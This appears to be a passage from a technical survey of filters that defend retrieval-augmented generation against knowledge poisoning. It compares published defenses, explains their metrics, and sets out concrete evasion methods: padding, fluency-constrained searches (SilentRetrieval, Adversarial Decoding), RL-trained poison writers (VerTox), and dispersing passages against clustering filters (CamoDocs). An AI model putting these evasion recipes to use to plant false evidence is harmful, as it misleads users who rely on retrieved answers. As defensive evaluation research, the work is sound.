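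Testing only one cue can also mislead. The table shows how many percentage points each edit added to the miss rate of Kumar and Sahaym's scorer.

| Edit | Medical | Financial |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the copied question | +0.9 | +42.1 |
| Pad to a normal length | +98.3 | +1.4 |

If a tester only deleted the question from the medical poison, the scorer would appear robust because it could still rely on length. The same deletion in the financial collection would suggest that the scorer is not robust. This problem already appears in published work. The papers on TrustRAG and on TriShieldRAG, a layered defense, each report one control, with opposite conclusions.

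### Why a good ranking can hide a failed filter

After the padding, Kumar and Sahaym's scorer missed nearly every poisoned passage but still had an AUROC of 0.953. Padding can lower the scores of poisoned passages without changing how the passages rank. Suppose a filter removes passages that score above 0.5, and padding lowers three poisoned passages from about 0.9 to about 0.4. If every clean passage scores 0.2 or less, the AUROC is still 1, but the filter now misses all three poisoned passages.

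Kumar and Sahaym removed the length feature from their scorer to find out why it missed poison padded with shuffled words. The miss rate fell from 98.8% to 2.6%. The scorer had learned in training that short passages are poison, so padding a poisoned passage to a normal length lowered its score. Because of the other features, the padded poison still scored higher than most clean passages, but no longer above the threshold.

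They call this calibration collapse. An operator can partly repair it by moving the threshold. At a threshold that removes 5% of clean passages, the scorer would have missed 32.1% of the padded poison instead of 98.6%. But the operator must choose a threshold without seeing the attacker's passages. When Kumar and Sahaym reset the threshold using only clean passages' scores, the miss rate on poison padded with real sentences fell from 98.3% to 75.0%, and the false-positive rate rose by 1.5 percentage points.

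In a signal collapse, the detector also stops ranking poisoned passages above clean ones, so no threshold can separate them. When the copied question and unusual length were removed from the medical poison, the scorer's AUROC was about 0.5, which is chance. RAGuard's failure on Natural Questions was mostly a signal collapse. Its miss rate rose from 21.6% to 79.6% when the copied question was removed, even though the threshold was set to remove 5% of clean passages in both tests.

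Dahal and Xiong found that two detectors lost their signal particularly abruptly when more passages were poisoned. The detectors measure how the retrieval scores within a retrieved set differ from one another, and the system declines to answer if the set looks abnormal. On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage per question, each detector stopped 59 of the 60 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, at a false-positive rate of 1%. With five poisoned passages, neither stopped any of the 96 attacks, and the AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46. One poisoned passage stands out among four clean ones, but when five were planted, all five retrieved passages were poisoned, so none stood out. Even a threshold meant to flag 20% of clean sets caught no more than four of the 96 attacks.

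The attacker can choose the number of passages to suit the defense. In all 96 successful attacks with five passages, at least one passage would have produced the attacker's answer by itself. An attacker who expects a clustering filter can plant only one passage, which leaves no cluster to detect but lowers the success rate (from 96 of 100 to 60 of 100 in this test). A detection result for one number of passages is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter detects attacks with a different number.

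On financial documents, TrustRAG's clustering stage missed only 0.9% of the poison, but it also removed 66.5% of the clean passages. Kumar and Sahaym suggest comparing defenses at the same false-positive rate, such as 5%, rather than at the threshold each designer chose.

The share of clean passages a filter removes can also be very different from the share its designer intended. Kumar and Sahaym fitted their own version of DRS, a filter that looks for unusual embedding vectors, on 199 clean documents, too few for vectors with 384 dimensions. It was supposed to remove 1% of clean passages but removed 94.5% of those in the medical collection, which made its miss rate look excellent. After they corrected the fit, DRS removed 3.5% of the clean passages and missed 70% of the poisoned passages.

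When a test is easy because the poison carries a strong cue, the scores move toward 0 or 1, and nearly any threshold in between gives the same result. Such a test cannot show that the threshold is well chosen. Kumar and Sahaym compared three ways of setting the threshold in 26 combinations of collection and poison, and in 12 of them all three led to the same decision on every passage.

### Counting only passages that reach the model

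An edit that removes a cue can also cost a passage its place in the retrieved set, or its false claim. Kumar and Sahaym therefore count an altered passage as a success only if it meets three conditions:

- the retriever still returns it for its target question
- it still makes the false claim
- the filter lets it through.

For passages that keep the false claim, the share that reaches the model is

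share reaching the model = retrieval survival × miss rate,

as long as the miss rate covers only passages that the retriever returned. If the miss rate also covered unretrieved passages, this formula would be wrong.

The table shows it applied to edits tested against Kumar and Sahaym's scorer. In the "mimicry" edits, the attacker takes a genuine passage and changes only the target fact and the length.

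| Collection and edit | Retrieval survival | Miss rate | Share reaching the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, question deleted and length padded | 0.18 | 1.000 | 0.18 |
| Natural Questions, mimicry | 0.862 | 0.948 | 0.82 |
| Medical, mimicry | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.96 |
| Legal, mimicry | 0.757 | 0.497 | 0.38 |

Only 18 of 100 planted passages reach the model in the first attack, compared with about 82 in the second. Yet by miss rate alone, the first attack looks completely successful and better than the second. The 82 passages that fail in the first attack are not evidence that the filter works, because the retriever kept them out before the filter could check them.

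Poisoned text that reaches the model may not change its answer. Kumar and Sahaym tested this last step on only one very small language model, and only with poison they had not yet edited. The success rate of a complete attack could therefore be well below these shares.

The paper also reports one attack that adapts to its scorer. The attacker starts from a mimicry passage and replaces words one by one. The attacker can query the system up to 500 times per passage to check whether a changed version got through, and learns only yes or no. The attacker also uses a separate small embedding model to keep the passage close to the question. The scorer missed 3.0% of the PoisonedRAG passages without the copied question before the attack and 97.7% after it. The share of passages still retrieved fell from 99% to 87%, so 85% of the planted passages were both retrieved and missed by the scorer, and reached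 the model.

Kumar and Sahaym then tested the other defenses on the same passages, without adapting the passages further. RAGuard's miss rate rose from 16.2% to 89.7% and RAGDefender's from zero to 36.8%, while TrustRAG's clustering stage still missed only 6.9%. But TrustRAG's false-positive rate rose from 19.8% to 48.7%, so it caught the poisoned passages partly by removing almost half of the clean ones. An attack designed for TrustRAG or RAGDefender would probably do better, so these miss rates are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve.

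The study is small. Its collections have between 21,000 and 34,000 documents, while the original PoisonedRAG tests used millions, and each result is based on 40 questions. It used one retriever and no reranker. In a larger collection, clean passages would displace more of the poisoned ones that lack a copied question. Kumar and Sahaym also wrote their own versions of all seven published defenses and ran the released code for only two. The trouble with DRS shows that such a version can behave very differently from the original. They also generated most of the poisoned text from templates. The RAGuard result is stronger on this point because it uses the original PoisonedRAG text.

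The two measurements are better at identifying easy tests than at predicting how well a particular defense will do. Kumar and Sahaym compared miss rates with and without a cue for 90 combinations of collection, attack and defense, and in 40 of them removing the cue changed the miss rate in the opposite direction from the one expected from the measurements. Good values also don't show that a test is hard, because the poison may have cues that nobody has measured. A contradiction filter in the same study did badly even on the easy poison, so a strong cue doesn't help every defense.

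### Wrong answers that the defense causes

Dahal and Xiong compare a defense's effect on clean and on poisoned documents, with everything else held fixed, to find wrong answers that the defense causes. The table shows how many of 100 HotpotQA answers contained the attacker's answer, with one poisoned passage per question and their adapted version of TrustRAG.

| | Without TrustRAG | With TrustRAG |
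|---|---|---|
| Clean documents | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned documents | 60 | 60 |

The lower row suggests that TrustRAG did nothing. In fact it removed the attacker's answer from 20 replies and introduced it in 20 others. Let P be the share of questions on which the defense prevents the attacker's answer and J the share on which it introduces it. The net reduction is

N = P − J = r_p0 − r_p1,

where r_p0 and r_p1 are the rates on poisoned documents without and with the defense. Here N = 20 − 20 = 0 percentage points. A paper that only followed up the 60 original successes would report that the defense had stopped a third of them.

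Comparing results on poisoned and clean documents is not enough by itself. Without TrustRAG, poisoning raised the count of the attacker's answer from 17 to 60, an increase of 43. With TrustRAG, it raised the count from 29 to 60, an increase of 31. The increase was 12 points smaller only because the attacker's answer became more common on clean documents. For this reason, Dahal and Xiong report the absolute rates along with the differences.

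All these counts come from string matching, so Dahal and Xiong read the 40 pairs of replies in which the result differed. They confirmed 16 of the 20 prevented attacks but only six of the 20 introduced ones. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false answer while questioning it. TrustRAG therefore caused some new failures, but far fewer than the raw count of 20.

The scoring method can reverse a comparison between two defenses. On Natural Questions with one poisoned passage, string matching found the attacker's answer in 46 replies with TrustRAG and 42 with a keyword-based version of RobustRAG. When a language model judged which replies endorsed the false answer, the counts were 7 for TrustRAG and 20 for RobustRAG.

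Some failures that a defense introduces remain even with better scoring. Dahal and Xiong also tried instructing the model to be careful with unreliable evidence, which made the system easier to poison in their tests. By the judge's count, endorsements of the attacker's answer rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

When the judge gave a definite yes or no about endorsement, it matched human readers in 64 of 69 cases, but it often gave no definite answer. With clean documents, it could not determine whether TrustRAG's answer was correct for 147 of 200 HotpotQA questions. These experiments therefore don't show how much TrustRAG's caution hurts ordinary users.

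### Thirteen attacks against seven defenses

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues does measure that effect. It tests 13 attacks against seven defenses on five standard question sets and ten enlarged versions of them. Seven of the attacks are meant to produce a particular false answer. The other six are meant to make the system refuse to answer, three of them only when the question contains a trigger phrase.

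The table shows results on Natural Questions for the black-box version of PoisonedRAG and for the stronger variant of CorruptRAG. Accuracy, the share of questions the system answers correctly, was 82% without an attack. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions and judged the answers.

| Defense | PoisonedRAG: ASR | PoisonedRAG: accuracy | CorruptRAG: ASR | CorruptRAG: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% | 88% | 4% |
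| Paraphrasing the question | 62% | 25% | 83% | 4% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 27% | 89% | 4% |
| Filter for unusually long embedding vectors | 61% | 27% | 89% | 4% |
| InstructRAG (the model explains how the passages support its answer) | 57% | 39% | 62% | 37% |
| Astute RAG | 58% | 39% | 69% | 23% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 43% | 26% | 46% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 68% | 4% | 70% |

The two filters that judge passages one at a time had almost no effect. InstructRAG and Astute RAG did little against PoisonedRAG, but they were very good at preventing refusals, reducing the success of one refusal attack from 87% to 1% or less. A defense tested only on refusal attacks would look much stronger than it is against attacks that cause false answers.

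TrustRAG looks far better than the rest, with a reported false-positive rate of only 3% against PoisonedRAG. But about 96% of the retrieved passages were poisoned, so it had very few clean passages to remove by mistake. A filter that removed every passage would have been right about 96% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues enlarged Natural Questions by adding five correct texts per question, so that the retrieved sets contained more clean passages. They used GPT-4o-mini to write these texts and put the question in front of each one, as PoisonedRAG does with its false texts. On this version, TrustRAG removed 97% of the poisoned passages, but its false-positive rate was 94%. According to the logs, it often discarded the whole retrieved set, even when every passage was clean.

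With 30 correct texts added per question, PoisonedRAG succeeded 3% of the time, with or without TrustRAG. But the system answered 89% of the questions correctly without TrustRAG and 73% with it. For a collection like this, TrustRAG would lower accuracy by 16 percentage points without adding protection against this attack.

None of the 13 attacks adapts to the defense it faces, so even TrustRAG's low ASR was measured only against static attacks. The 94% is probably too high for TrustRAG's everyday false-positive rate, since real articles rarely begin with the user's question and differ more from one another than texts by the same model. The 3% is too low, since TrustRAG's clustering stage removed 15% of clean passages in Kumar and Sahaym's test on Natural Questions, where the retrieved sets included more of them. A better estimate would need a collection with several genuine, independently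 written passages for each question.

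## Perplexity and other filters that look for unnatural text

How well a perplexity filter works depends mainly on how the attacker produced the wording of the poisoned passages. A perplexity filter barely reduced PoisonedRAG's success in the benchmark of 13 attacks. The same type of filter catches every passage of another kind of poison while removing almost no clean text.

### How a perplexity filter works

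A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number for the whole passage. For a passage w with L tokens,

PPL(w) = exp( −(1/L) · Σ log P(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1}) ).

The formula averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities and then exponentiates the result. If every token were as hard to predict as the roll of a fair six-sided die, the perplexity would be 6.

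The first row gives hypothetical model probabilities for the sentence "The sky is blue", with each word treated as one token. The other two rows change only the last word.

| Last word | P(The) | P(sky) | P(is) | P(last word) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 8 |
| green | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 18 |
| carburetor | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.000005 | 141 |

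For "blue", the negative logarithms are 2.30, 3.91, 1.39 and 0.69. Their average is 2.07, and exp(2.07) is about 8. The false sentence scores about twice as high as the true one, while the nonsensical one scores almost 18 times as high. In a passage of 100 tokens, replacing "blue" with "green" would raise the perplexity by only about 3%, so perplexity is almost no help in detecting a single false word.

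To set a threshold, the operator computes the perplexity of many clean passages and picks a high percentile. A threshold at the 99th percentile should remove about 1% of clean text. Kumar and Sahaym set their threshold this way using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and their filter removed 0.3% of the clean passages across their four collections. Scoring the ten passages retrieved for a question took about half a second on a desktop processor.

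### Token strings and fluent text

Many early poisoning attacks used HotFlip, a gradient method that starts with a row of placeholder tokens and repeatedly replaces one with whichever token most increases the passage's similarity to the target questions. The search doesn't require neighboring tokens to fit together, so it produces a string of word fragments. In *Controlled Generation of Natural Adversarial Documents for Stealthy Retrieval Poisoning*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024) used GPT-2 to compare the perplexity of such strings with that of MS-MARCO's web documents. 99% of the clean documents had a perplexity below 220, while the lowest for any HotFlip document was 1,308. Any threshold between those two values would catch every HotFlip document and wrongly flag at most 1% of the clean ones.

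A language model, by contrast, writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns a high probability, and text made of probable tokens has low perplexity by definition, whether it is true or false. An attacker who lets a language model write the passage can therefore get past the filter without trying to. *CPA-RAG* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses no gradients. Several language models rewrite a false passage until its average similarity to the question, measured with three public retrievers, is at least as high as it would be with the question placed in front of the passage. With GPT-4o answering Natural Questions, this attack succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 83% for black-box PoisonedRAG.

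### Building fluency into the attack

Some attacks need a search, for example to match questions the attacker hasn't seen. The attacker can still evade a perplexity filter by restricting the search to words to which a language model assigns high probability, or by penalizing high perplexity in the objective.

**Adversarial Decoding** restricts the words. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov wanted a single document that a retriever would return for any question containing a trigger word, such as a brand name. The attack builds the document token by token:

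1. For each of 50 partial documents, a language model lists its ten most probable next tokens.
2. The attacker appends each candidate and measures the average similarity to 128 sample questions that contain the trigger.
3. The attacker keeps the 50 best documents and repeats the process, up to 32 tokens.

The restriction kept the documents' perplexities within the range of clean text. The retriever still ranked the document first for 53% of trigger questions, compared with 55% for HotFlip. But the text was mostly the trigger word repeated in broken sentences. A second filter, which used two language models to check whether a text was meaningless, unintelligible or gibberish, caught all of these documents and removed no clean ones.

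The researchers then adapted the attack to this second filter too, by asking Llama 3.1 8B whether each partial document was unintelligible and adding the probability of the answer "No" to the document's score. The document ranked first for 37% of questions, down from 53%. The second filter caught only 20% of the documents at a setting that removed 6% of clean text, and 70% at one that removed 16%.

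Those percentages come from ten trigger words with one document each. In a larger test, with 500 documents meant to match any question, the filter caught 57% of them and removed 9% of clean text. But that attack was much weaker, getting a document into the top ten for only 8% of questions. Both tests measured only retrieval, not whether the documents changed any answers. The trigger documents reached the top ten for 64% of questions on the retriever the attacker had optimized for, but for only about 2% on two other retrievers.

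**SilentRetrieval** uses a penalty. For a document d and a question Q, the attack in *SilentRetrieval* maximizes

Sim(Q, d) − 0.1 · max(0, PPL(d) − 50).

The perplexity limit of 50 is based on clean Natural Questions passages, which have a mean perplexity of 28.4 and a 95th percentile of 48.6. The search starts from the genuine passage that ranks first for the question, changes up to three tokens at a time, and rejects any version above the limit. Llama 2 then adds a sentence that states the false claim in the same style as the passage.

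With one planted passage per question, SilentRetrieval got its passage into the top ten for 84.6% of questions, and the model endorsed the false answer for 57.5%. The passages had an average perplexity of 32.4. A separate perplexity check with a threshold of 50 caught 8.7% of them and removed just under 5% of clean passages, so it barely distinguished the two. It caught 94% of the passages from a gradient attack with no fluency penalty. Human readers flagged 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's passages and 7.3% of clean ones, but with 150 passages of each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

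The table shows what happened when the attacker chose a stricter or looser limit.

| Perplexity limit | Average perplexity | Passage in top ten | False answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.7 | 76.3% | 49.2% |
| 50 | 32.4 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 80 | 53.7 | 87.9% | 59.1% |

With a perplexity limit of 30, the poisoned passages were more predictable on average than the clean text, and the attack still succeeded on almost half the questions. Lowering the filter's threshold enough to catch these passages would also remove a large share of the clean ones. Changing the scoring model doesn't help much either, since 91% of the passages that met the limit under GPT-2 also passed a threshold set with Llama 2.

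The attack takes about 15 minutes per passage and needs the gradients of a retriever. The answering models in the study date from 2023, so the success rates may be lower with current models.

**VerTox** avoids the search for each passage. Huang, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *VerTox*, used reinforcement learning to train small language models to write the poison. The model receives a question and the genuine passage that ranks first for it, and writes a passage meant to outrank and contradict the genuine one. Its reward is

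R = λ_rank · R_rank + λ_fact · R_fact − λ_rep · R_rep − λ_len · R_len,

where the λs are weights.

- R_rank compares the similarity scores of the false and the genuine passage. It divides the difference by the room left above the genuine passage's score, which can be at most 1. A lead of 0.1 over a genuine passage that scores 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5, while the same lead over one that scores 0.5 counts as 0.2.
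- R_fact measures contradiction. A second model estimates how well each passage supports the other, and the reward is high only if support is low in both directions. Merely adding a false sentence to the genuine passage, or deleting a true one, earns less.
- R_rep is a penalty for repeating the question more closely than the genuine passage does.
- R_len is a penalty for a length too far from that of the genuine passage.

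The objective has no term that rewards fluency, but the passages are fluent because a language model writes them. On questions of the kind it was trained on, their average perplexity was between 12 and 32, depending on the model, compared with 6,080 for HotFlip. Llama 3.2 1B computed these values, so they aren't comparable with those from GPT-2. The two penalties also discourage copying the question and writing passages of unusual length, both of which made earlier poisoned passages easy to detect.

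Passages from the most effective version, which is based on a model with two billion parameters, ranked first for 84% of these questions. Each passage took under a second to write, compared with eight minutes for HotFlip. The attack also transferred to five rankers it had not been trained against, including a commercial one from Cohere. Its passages ranked first for 68% to 89% of questions on average across these rankers. Adversarial Decoding's documents hardly transferred, probably because they exploit quirks of one retriever, whereas a VerTox passage is actually about the question.

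On 100 questions, VerTox reduced the accuracy of two answering models from 70% to about 30%. The attack changes facts without aiming for a particular false answer, so this drop isn't an attack success rate. Huang and colleagues didn't test their passages against any filter. The passages' low perplexities make evasion likely, but nobody has measured how often filters miss them.

### Why published results disagree

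*Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* (2026) reports much more favorable results for perplexity filters. It finds that text from existing attacks often differs so sharply from clean text that a trivial perplexity filter can reach an AUROC of 0.9 or more. The paper uses this to argue for a better attack, DirtyRAG, which generates its passages without access to the user's question and, according to the paper, withstands standard defenses.

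Kumar and Sahaym's results show how much the answer can vary. They tested one GPT-2 filter on PoisonedRAG passages in four collections.

| Collection | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Miss rate if the filter may remove 5% of clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 100% | 0.5% | 81% |
| Medical | 6% | 0% | 5% |
| Financial | 100% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Legal | 55% | 0% | 39% |

The AUROC was 0.993 on the medical collection but only 0.773 on Natural Questions, so a high AUROC on one set of poisoned texts may not carry over to another.

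Part of the difference comes from how the poison was written. The Natural Questions poison is the original text that GPT-4 wrote for PoisonedRAG, while Kumar and Sahaym generated the medical poison from templates, which produced less natural wording. But they also used templates for the financial poison, and the filter missed all of it. The clean text also matters because it determines the threshold. Suppose a poisoned passage has a perplexity of 60. In a collection of evenly edited abstracts with a 99th percentile of 50, the filter removes it. In a collection full of figures, tables and abbreviations, the 99th percentile might be 300, and the same passage gets through. The financial reports may have raised the threshold in this way.

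An attack's name also doesn't identify what generated its text. In the *SilentRetrieval* experiments, which used their own implementation of PoisonedRAG, a perplexity filter caught 79% of the PoisonedRAG passages, which had an average perplexity of 413. A perplexity this high suggests the white-box version, in which a gradient search alters the copied question, rather than GPT-4's fluent text. A result for one version doesn't apply to the other.

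### How padding moves the score

Perplexity is an average over tokens, so an attacker can change it without touching the false claim. Suppose the claim has n tokens with an average negative logarithm of a, and the attacker adds m tokens of filler with an average of b. If neither part affects how predictable the other is, the new average is

(n·a + m·b) / (n + m).

The table applies this to a claim of 40 tokens with an average of 5 and a filter with a threshold of 50.

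| Filler | Average of the filler | Average of the passage | Perplexity | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.0 | 148 | Removes it |
| 160 tokens of ordinary prose | 3 | 3.4 | 30 | Lets it through |
| 160 tokens in random order | 7 | 6.6 | 735 | Removes it |

Kumar and Sahaym measured both effects on the medical poison. Adding sentences from clean documents raised the GPT-2 filter's miss rate from 6% to 36%, while adding the same sentences with their words shuffled lowered it to zero. The clean sentences also made the passages harder to retrieve, but the retriever still returned 84% of them, so about 30% of the planted passages were both retrieved and missed by the filter. Padding with clean sentences requires no gradients, queries or knowledge of the threshold.

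One possible fix is to score parts of the passage separately. RAGuard compares the perplexity of a passage's two halves and treats a large gap as suspicious, which should expose unnatural text attached to normal text. But in the same padding test, RAGuard missed about half of the passages padded with clean sentences, even though it removed about 10% of clean passages.

The example above suggests why. If the 40-token claim comes first, the first half of the passage averages 3.8 and the second half 3.0, but the attacker can remove this gap by putting the claim in the middle, so that both halves average 3.4. Smaller chunks would isolate the claim better. But clean passages also contain short stretches that are hard to predict, such as lists of names or chemical formulas, so the operator would have to raise the threshold to avoid removing them. No chunk size helps against a passage that is fluent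 throughout.

GMTP scores only the tokens that contribute most to the passage's similarity to the question, which it finds using the retriever's gradients. It masks those tokens and uses another language model to estimate how probable each one is in its context. Padding should do less damage to this filter because most of the filler is never scored, but Kumar and Sahaym did not include GMTP in their padding experiment to test this. By their account, GMTP's own evaluation used poison with gradient-optimized tokens, the kind that stands out most. In a fluent passage about the right topic, the tokens that matter for retrieval are mostly ordinary topic words, which are easy to predict from their context.

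### Filters based on word counts

FilterRAG looks for a different kind of unnaturalness. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, observed that PoisonedRAG's passages pack words from the question and the false answer into very little text. Their filter has a small language model answer the question from each passage separately. It then computes

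density = (occurrences in the passage of words related to the question or that answer) / (number of different words in the passage),

and removes passages whose density reaches a threshold. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the threshold with a classifier trained on labeled poisoned and clean texts. It also uses perplexity, the probability of the small model's answer, and the count in the numerator.

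Suppose a poisoned passage has 25 different words, and related words occur 15 times. Its density is 15/25, or 0.6. A genuine article with 80 different words and 16 such occurrences has a density of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.4 separates them. If the attacker adds sentences containing 50 new, unrelated words, the density of the poisoned passage falls to 15/75, or 0.2, the same as the article's. The attacker's main obstacle is that the longer passage may no longer be retrieved. When a question has a short, direct answer, a genuine passage that answers it concisely could also have a high density, so the filter could reject it.

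The tests of FilterRAG did not cover such an attack, so its reported success is against a static one. Edemacu and colleagues assume an attacker who may know the retriever's parameters but not the filter. They planted PoisonedRAG's five passages per question, which predate the filter. Kumar and Sahaym reviewed published evaluations and found no test of FilterRAG without the copied question and no false-positive rate at its threshold.

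RAGuard's evaluation included two adaptive attacks, but neither removed the copied question, a cue that RAGuard later proved to depend on heavily. In the *SilentRetrieval* experiments, a simplified version of RAGuard trained on poisoned passages made with gradient-based methods caught 68% of that kind of passage but only 34% of SilentRetrieval's. It still caught about four times as many of SilentRetrieval's passages as the perplexity filter did, but the study gives no false-positive rate for this detector, so it may also have wrongly flagged many clean passages.

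## Filters that look for clusters of similar passages

TrustRAG, RAGDefender and GuardRAG look for groups of suspiciously similar retrieved passages, because an attacker who plants several texts for one question tends to produce such a group. These filters don't depend on clumsy wording, so they can catch fluent poisoned passages that get past a perplexity filter.

### Why planted passages lie close together

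Part of the reason is geometric. Let x_1 to x_n be the vectors of n passages, c their centroid (the average of the vectors) and q the vector of the question. Then

(1/n) · Σ ‖x_j − q‖² = (1/n) · Σ ‖x_j − c‖² + ‖c − q‖².

The passages' average squared distance from the question equals a measure of how spread out they are plus a term that can't be negative, so the spread can never exceed that average. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *CamoDocs* as background to an attack on clustering filters. An attacker who moves passages closer to the question so that they rank higher therefore limits how far apart they can be.

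Genuine passages also have to be close to the question to be retrieved. Planted passages stand out because the attacker usually makes them more similar than they need to be. A passage that begins with a copy of the question is closer to it than most articles are, and five versions of one claim written by the same model share much of their vocabulary.

Jiao and colleagues measured the effect for GuardRAG with three attacks on three question sets. In 896 of 900 cases, the poisoned passages were closer to one another, on average, than to the clean ones. For black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, the average distance was 0.38 between two poisoned passages, 0.68 between two clean ones, and 0.72 between a poisoned and a clean one. All vectors had length 1, so the largest possible distance was 2.

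### TrustRAG's clustering stage

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, combine a clustering stage with a later check of the remaining passages against the model's own knowledge. The clustering stage works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each retrieved passage into a vector.
2. K-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of group centers, divides the passages into two groups.
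3. The filter computes the average cosine similarity between the passages in each group. Above 0.88, it treats the group as suspicious.
4. A comparison of wording is meant to protect groups in which a planted passage has landed among clean ones.

Step 4 compares passages with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. "Tim Cook leads OpenAI today" and "Tim Cook now leads OpenAI" share four of their five words in order, for a score of 0.8. Two planted passages tend to score much higher than a planted passage paired with a clean one.

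Suppose the retriever returns three planted passages, A, B and C, and two genuine ones, D and E, with these hypothetical cosine similarities:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.93 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.70 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1 |

K-means puts A, B and C in one group and D and E in the other. The average similarities within the groups are 0.92 and 0.70, so TrustRAG removes the planted group and keeps the genuine one. If the attacker rewrites A, B and C so that their similarities to one another fall by 0.08, K-means still finds the same groups, but the planted group's average drops to 0.84. This is below the threshold, so all five passages reach the model.

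K-means returns two groups even when there is only one kind of passage. If all five passages are planted, both groups will probably be above the threshold, and the filter will remove everything.

Zhou and colleagues tested the clustering stage alone against PoisonedRAG, with Llama 3.1 8B as the answering model. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) by the number of planted passages among the five retrieved.

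| Planted passages | Natural Questions: no defense | Natural Questions: clustering | HotpotQA: no defense | HotpotQA: clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 81% | 47% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 94% | 2% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 97% | 12% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 99% | 6% |

Clustering stops most attacks that plant two or more passages but only some of those that plant one. Zhou and colleagues designed the clustering step to leave a lone planted passage for the knowledge check, which lowered the attack success rate on Natural Questions to 9%.

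### RAGDefender and GuardRAG

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) introduced RAGDefender as a filter that needs little compute and that an operator can add to any RAG system. It first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are planted, using the sizes of the clusters, the distinctive words that passages share, and how concentrated the vectors are. It then removes that many passages, choosing those closest together. In tests by Kumar and Sahaym, RAGDefender took 19 milliseconds per question on a desktop processor, compared with 125 for TrustRAG's clustering stage.

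RAGDefender estimates how many of the retrieved passages are planted and removes that many. It has no fixed similarity threshold for an attacker to stay under, but it depends on an accurate estimate. If it estimates three planted passages when there are five, two reach the model, and if it estimates two when there are none, it removes two genuine passages.

GuardRAG sets a new distance threshold for every question. It retrieves ten passages instead of five and drops near-duplicates (passages with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 to a higher-ranked one). It then measures the distance from each remaining passage to its nearest neighbor, sorts these distances, and puts the threshold in the middle of the largest gap between consecutive values. If the planted passages are very close together and the others are not, this gap separates the planted passages' distances from the others.

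A clustering algorithm then starts with every passage in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups until the distance between them exceeds the threshold. GuardRAG gives each resulting group of three or more passages a suspicion score,

S = cos(q, μ) · log(n + 1) / (σ + ε),

where μ is the centroid of the group, n the number of passages in it, σ their average distance from the centroid, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A group scores high if it is large, compact and close to the question. GuardRAG removes the highest-scoring group and passes everything else to the model.

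Two of Jiao and colleagues' examples show how much depends on the gap. In one, the question is what an association of football historians voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. Five planted passages say "World's Best Defender", when the correct answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper". In the other, the question is which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted passages name Montgomery County, four genuine ones correctly name Lehigh County, and the tenth is an apartment listing. The sorted nearest-neighbor distances are:

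| | Sorted distances |
|---|---|
| Schmeichel | 0.32, 0.32, 0.32, 0.34, 0.36, 0.61, 0.61, 0.74, 0.80, 0.95 |
| Macungie | 0.31, 0.31, 0.35, 0.35, 0.36, 0.36, 0.41, 0.53, 0.57, 0.82 |

For Schmeichel, the largest gap is between 0.36 and 0.61, so the threshold is 0.49. The five planted passages form one group, GuardRAG removes it, and the model answers correctly. For Macungie, the largest gap separates the apartment listing from everything else, so the threshold is 0.70. The planted and genuine passages merge into one group of nine, and GuardRAG removes them all. The model still names Lehigh County, but the only passage left is the apartment listing, which doesn't support that answer.

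GuardRAG also sets the threshold to zero if it comes out above 0.702, so no groups form and every passage reaches the model. The Macungie threshold was 0.697. If the listing's distance had been 0.84 instead of 0.82, the threshold would have been about 0.706, and GuardRAG would have let all five planted passages through.

GuardRAG removed all of the published black-box PoisonedRAG passages on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and 95% of them on MS-MARCO, with a false-positive rate between 3% and 10%. A separate test on HotpotQA, using Llama 2 13B and three planted passages per question, measured the effect of retrieving more passages. With five retrieved passages, filtering reduced the ASR from 76% to 8%, and the model answered 60% of the questions correctly. With ten, the ASR was 3% and accuracy was 86%. Most of the protection therefore comes from the filter, while the additional passages supply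 evidence that would otherwise be missing.

### CamoDocs: spreading the poison out

Jung and colleagues designed CamoDocs to plant many passages that don't form a tight cluster. The attacker doesn't know the parameters of the answering model or the retriever, so it uses a public embedding model as a surrogate encoder in place of the real one.

The attack doesn't copy the question. A language model writes five drafts that deal with the question honestly and five that support the false answer. The attack cuts each draft in half and pairs each honest half with a false one, which gives ten pairs. It then changes words in the honest halves to increase the dispersion loss,

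L = (1/β) · Σ ‖e_j − c‖,

where e_j is the surrogate encoder's vector for honest half j, c is the centroid of these vectors, and β is their number, here ten. L is the average distance from the centroid. If three vectors lay at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, the centroid would be 2 and L would be 2/3. Moving the outer two to 0 and 4 would double L.

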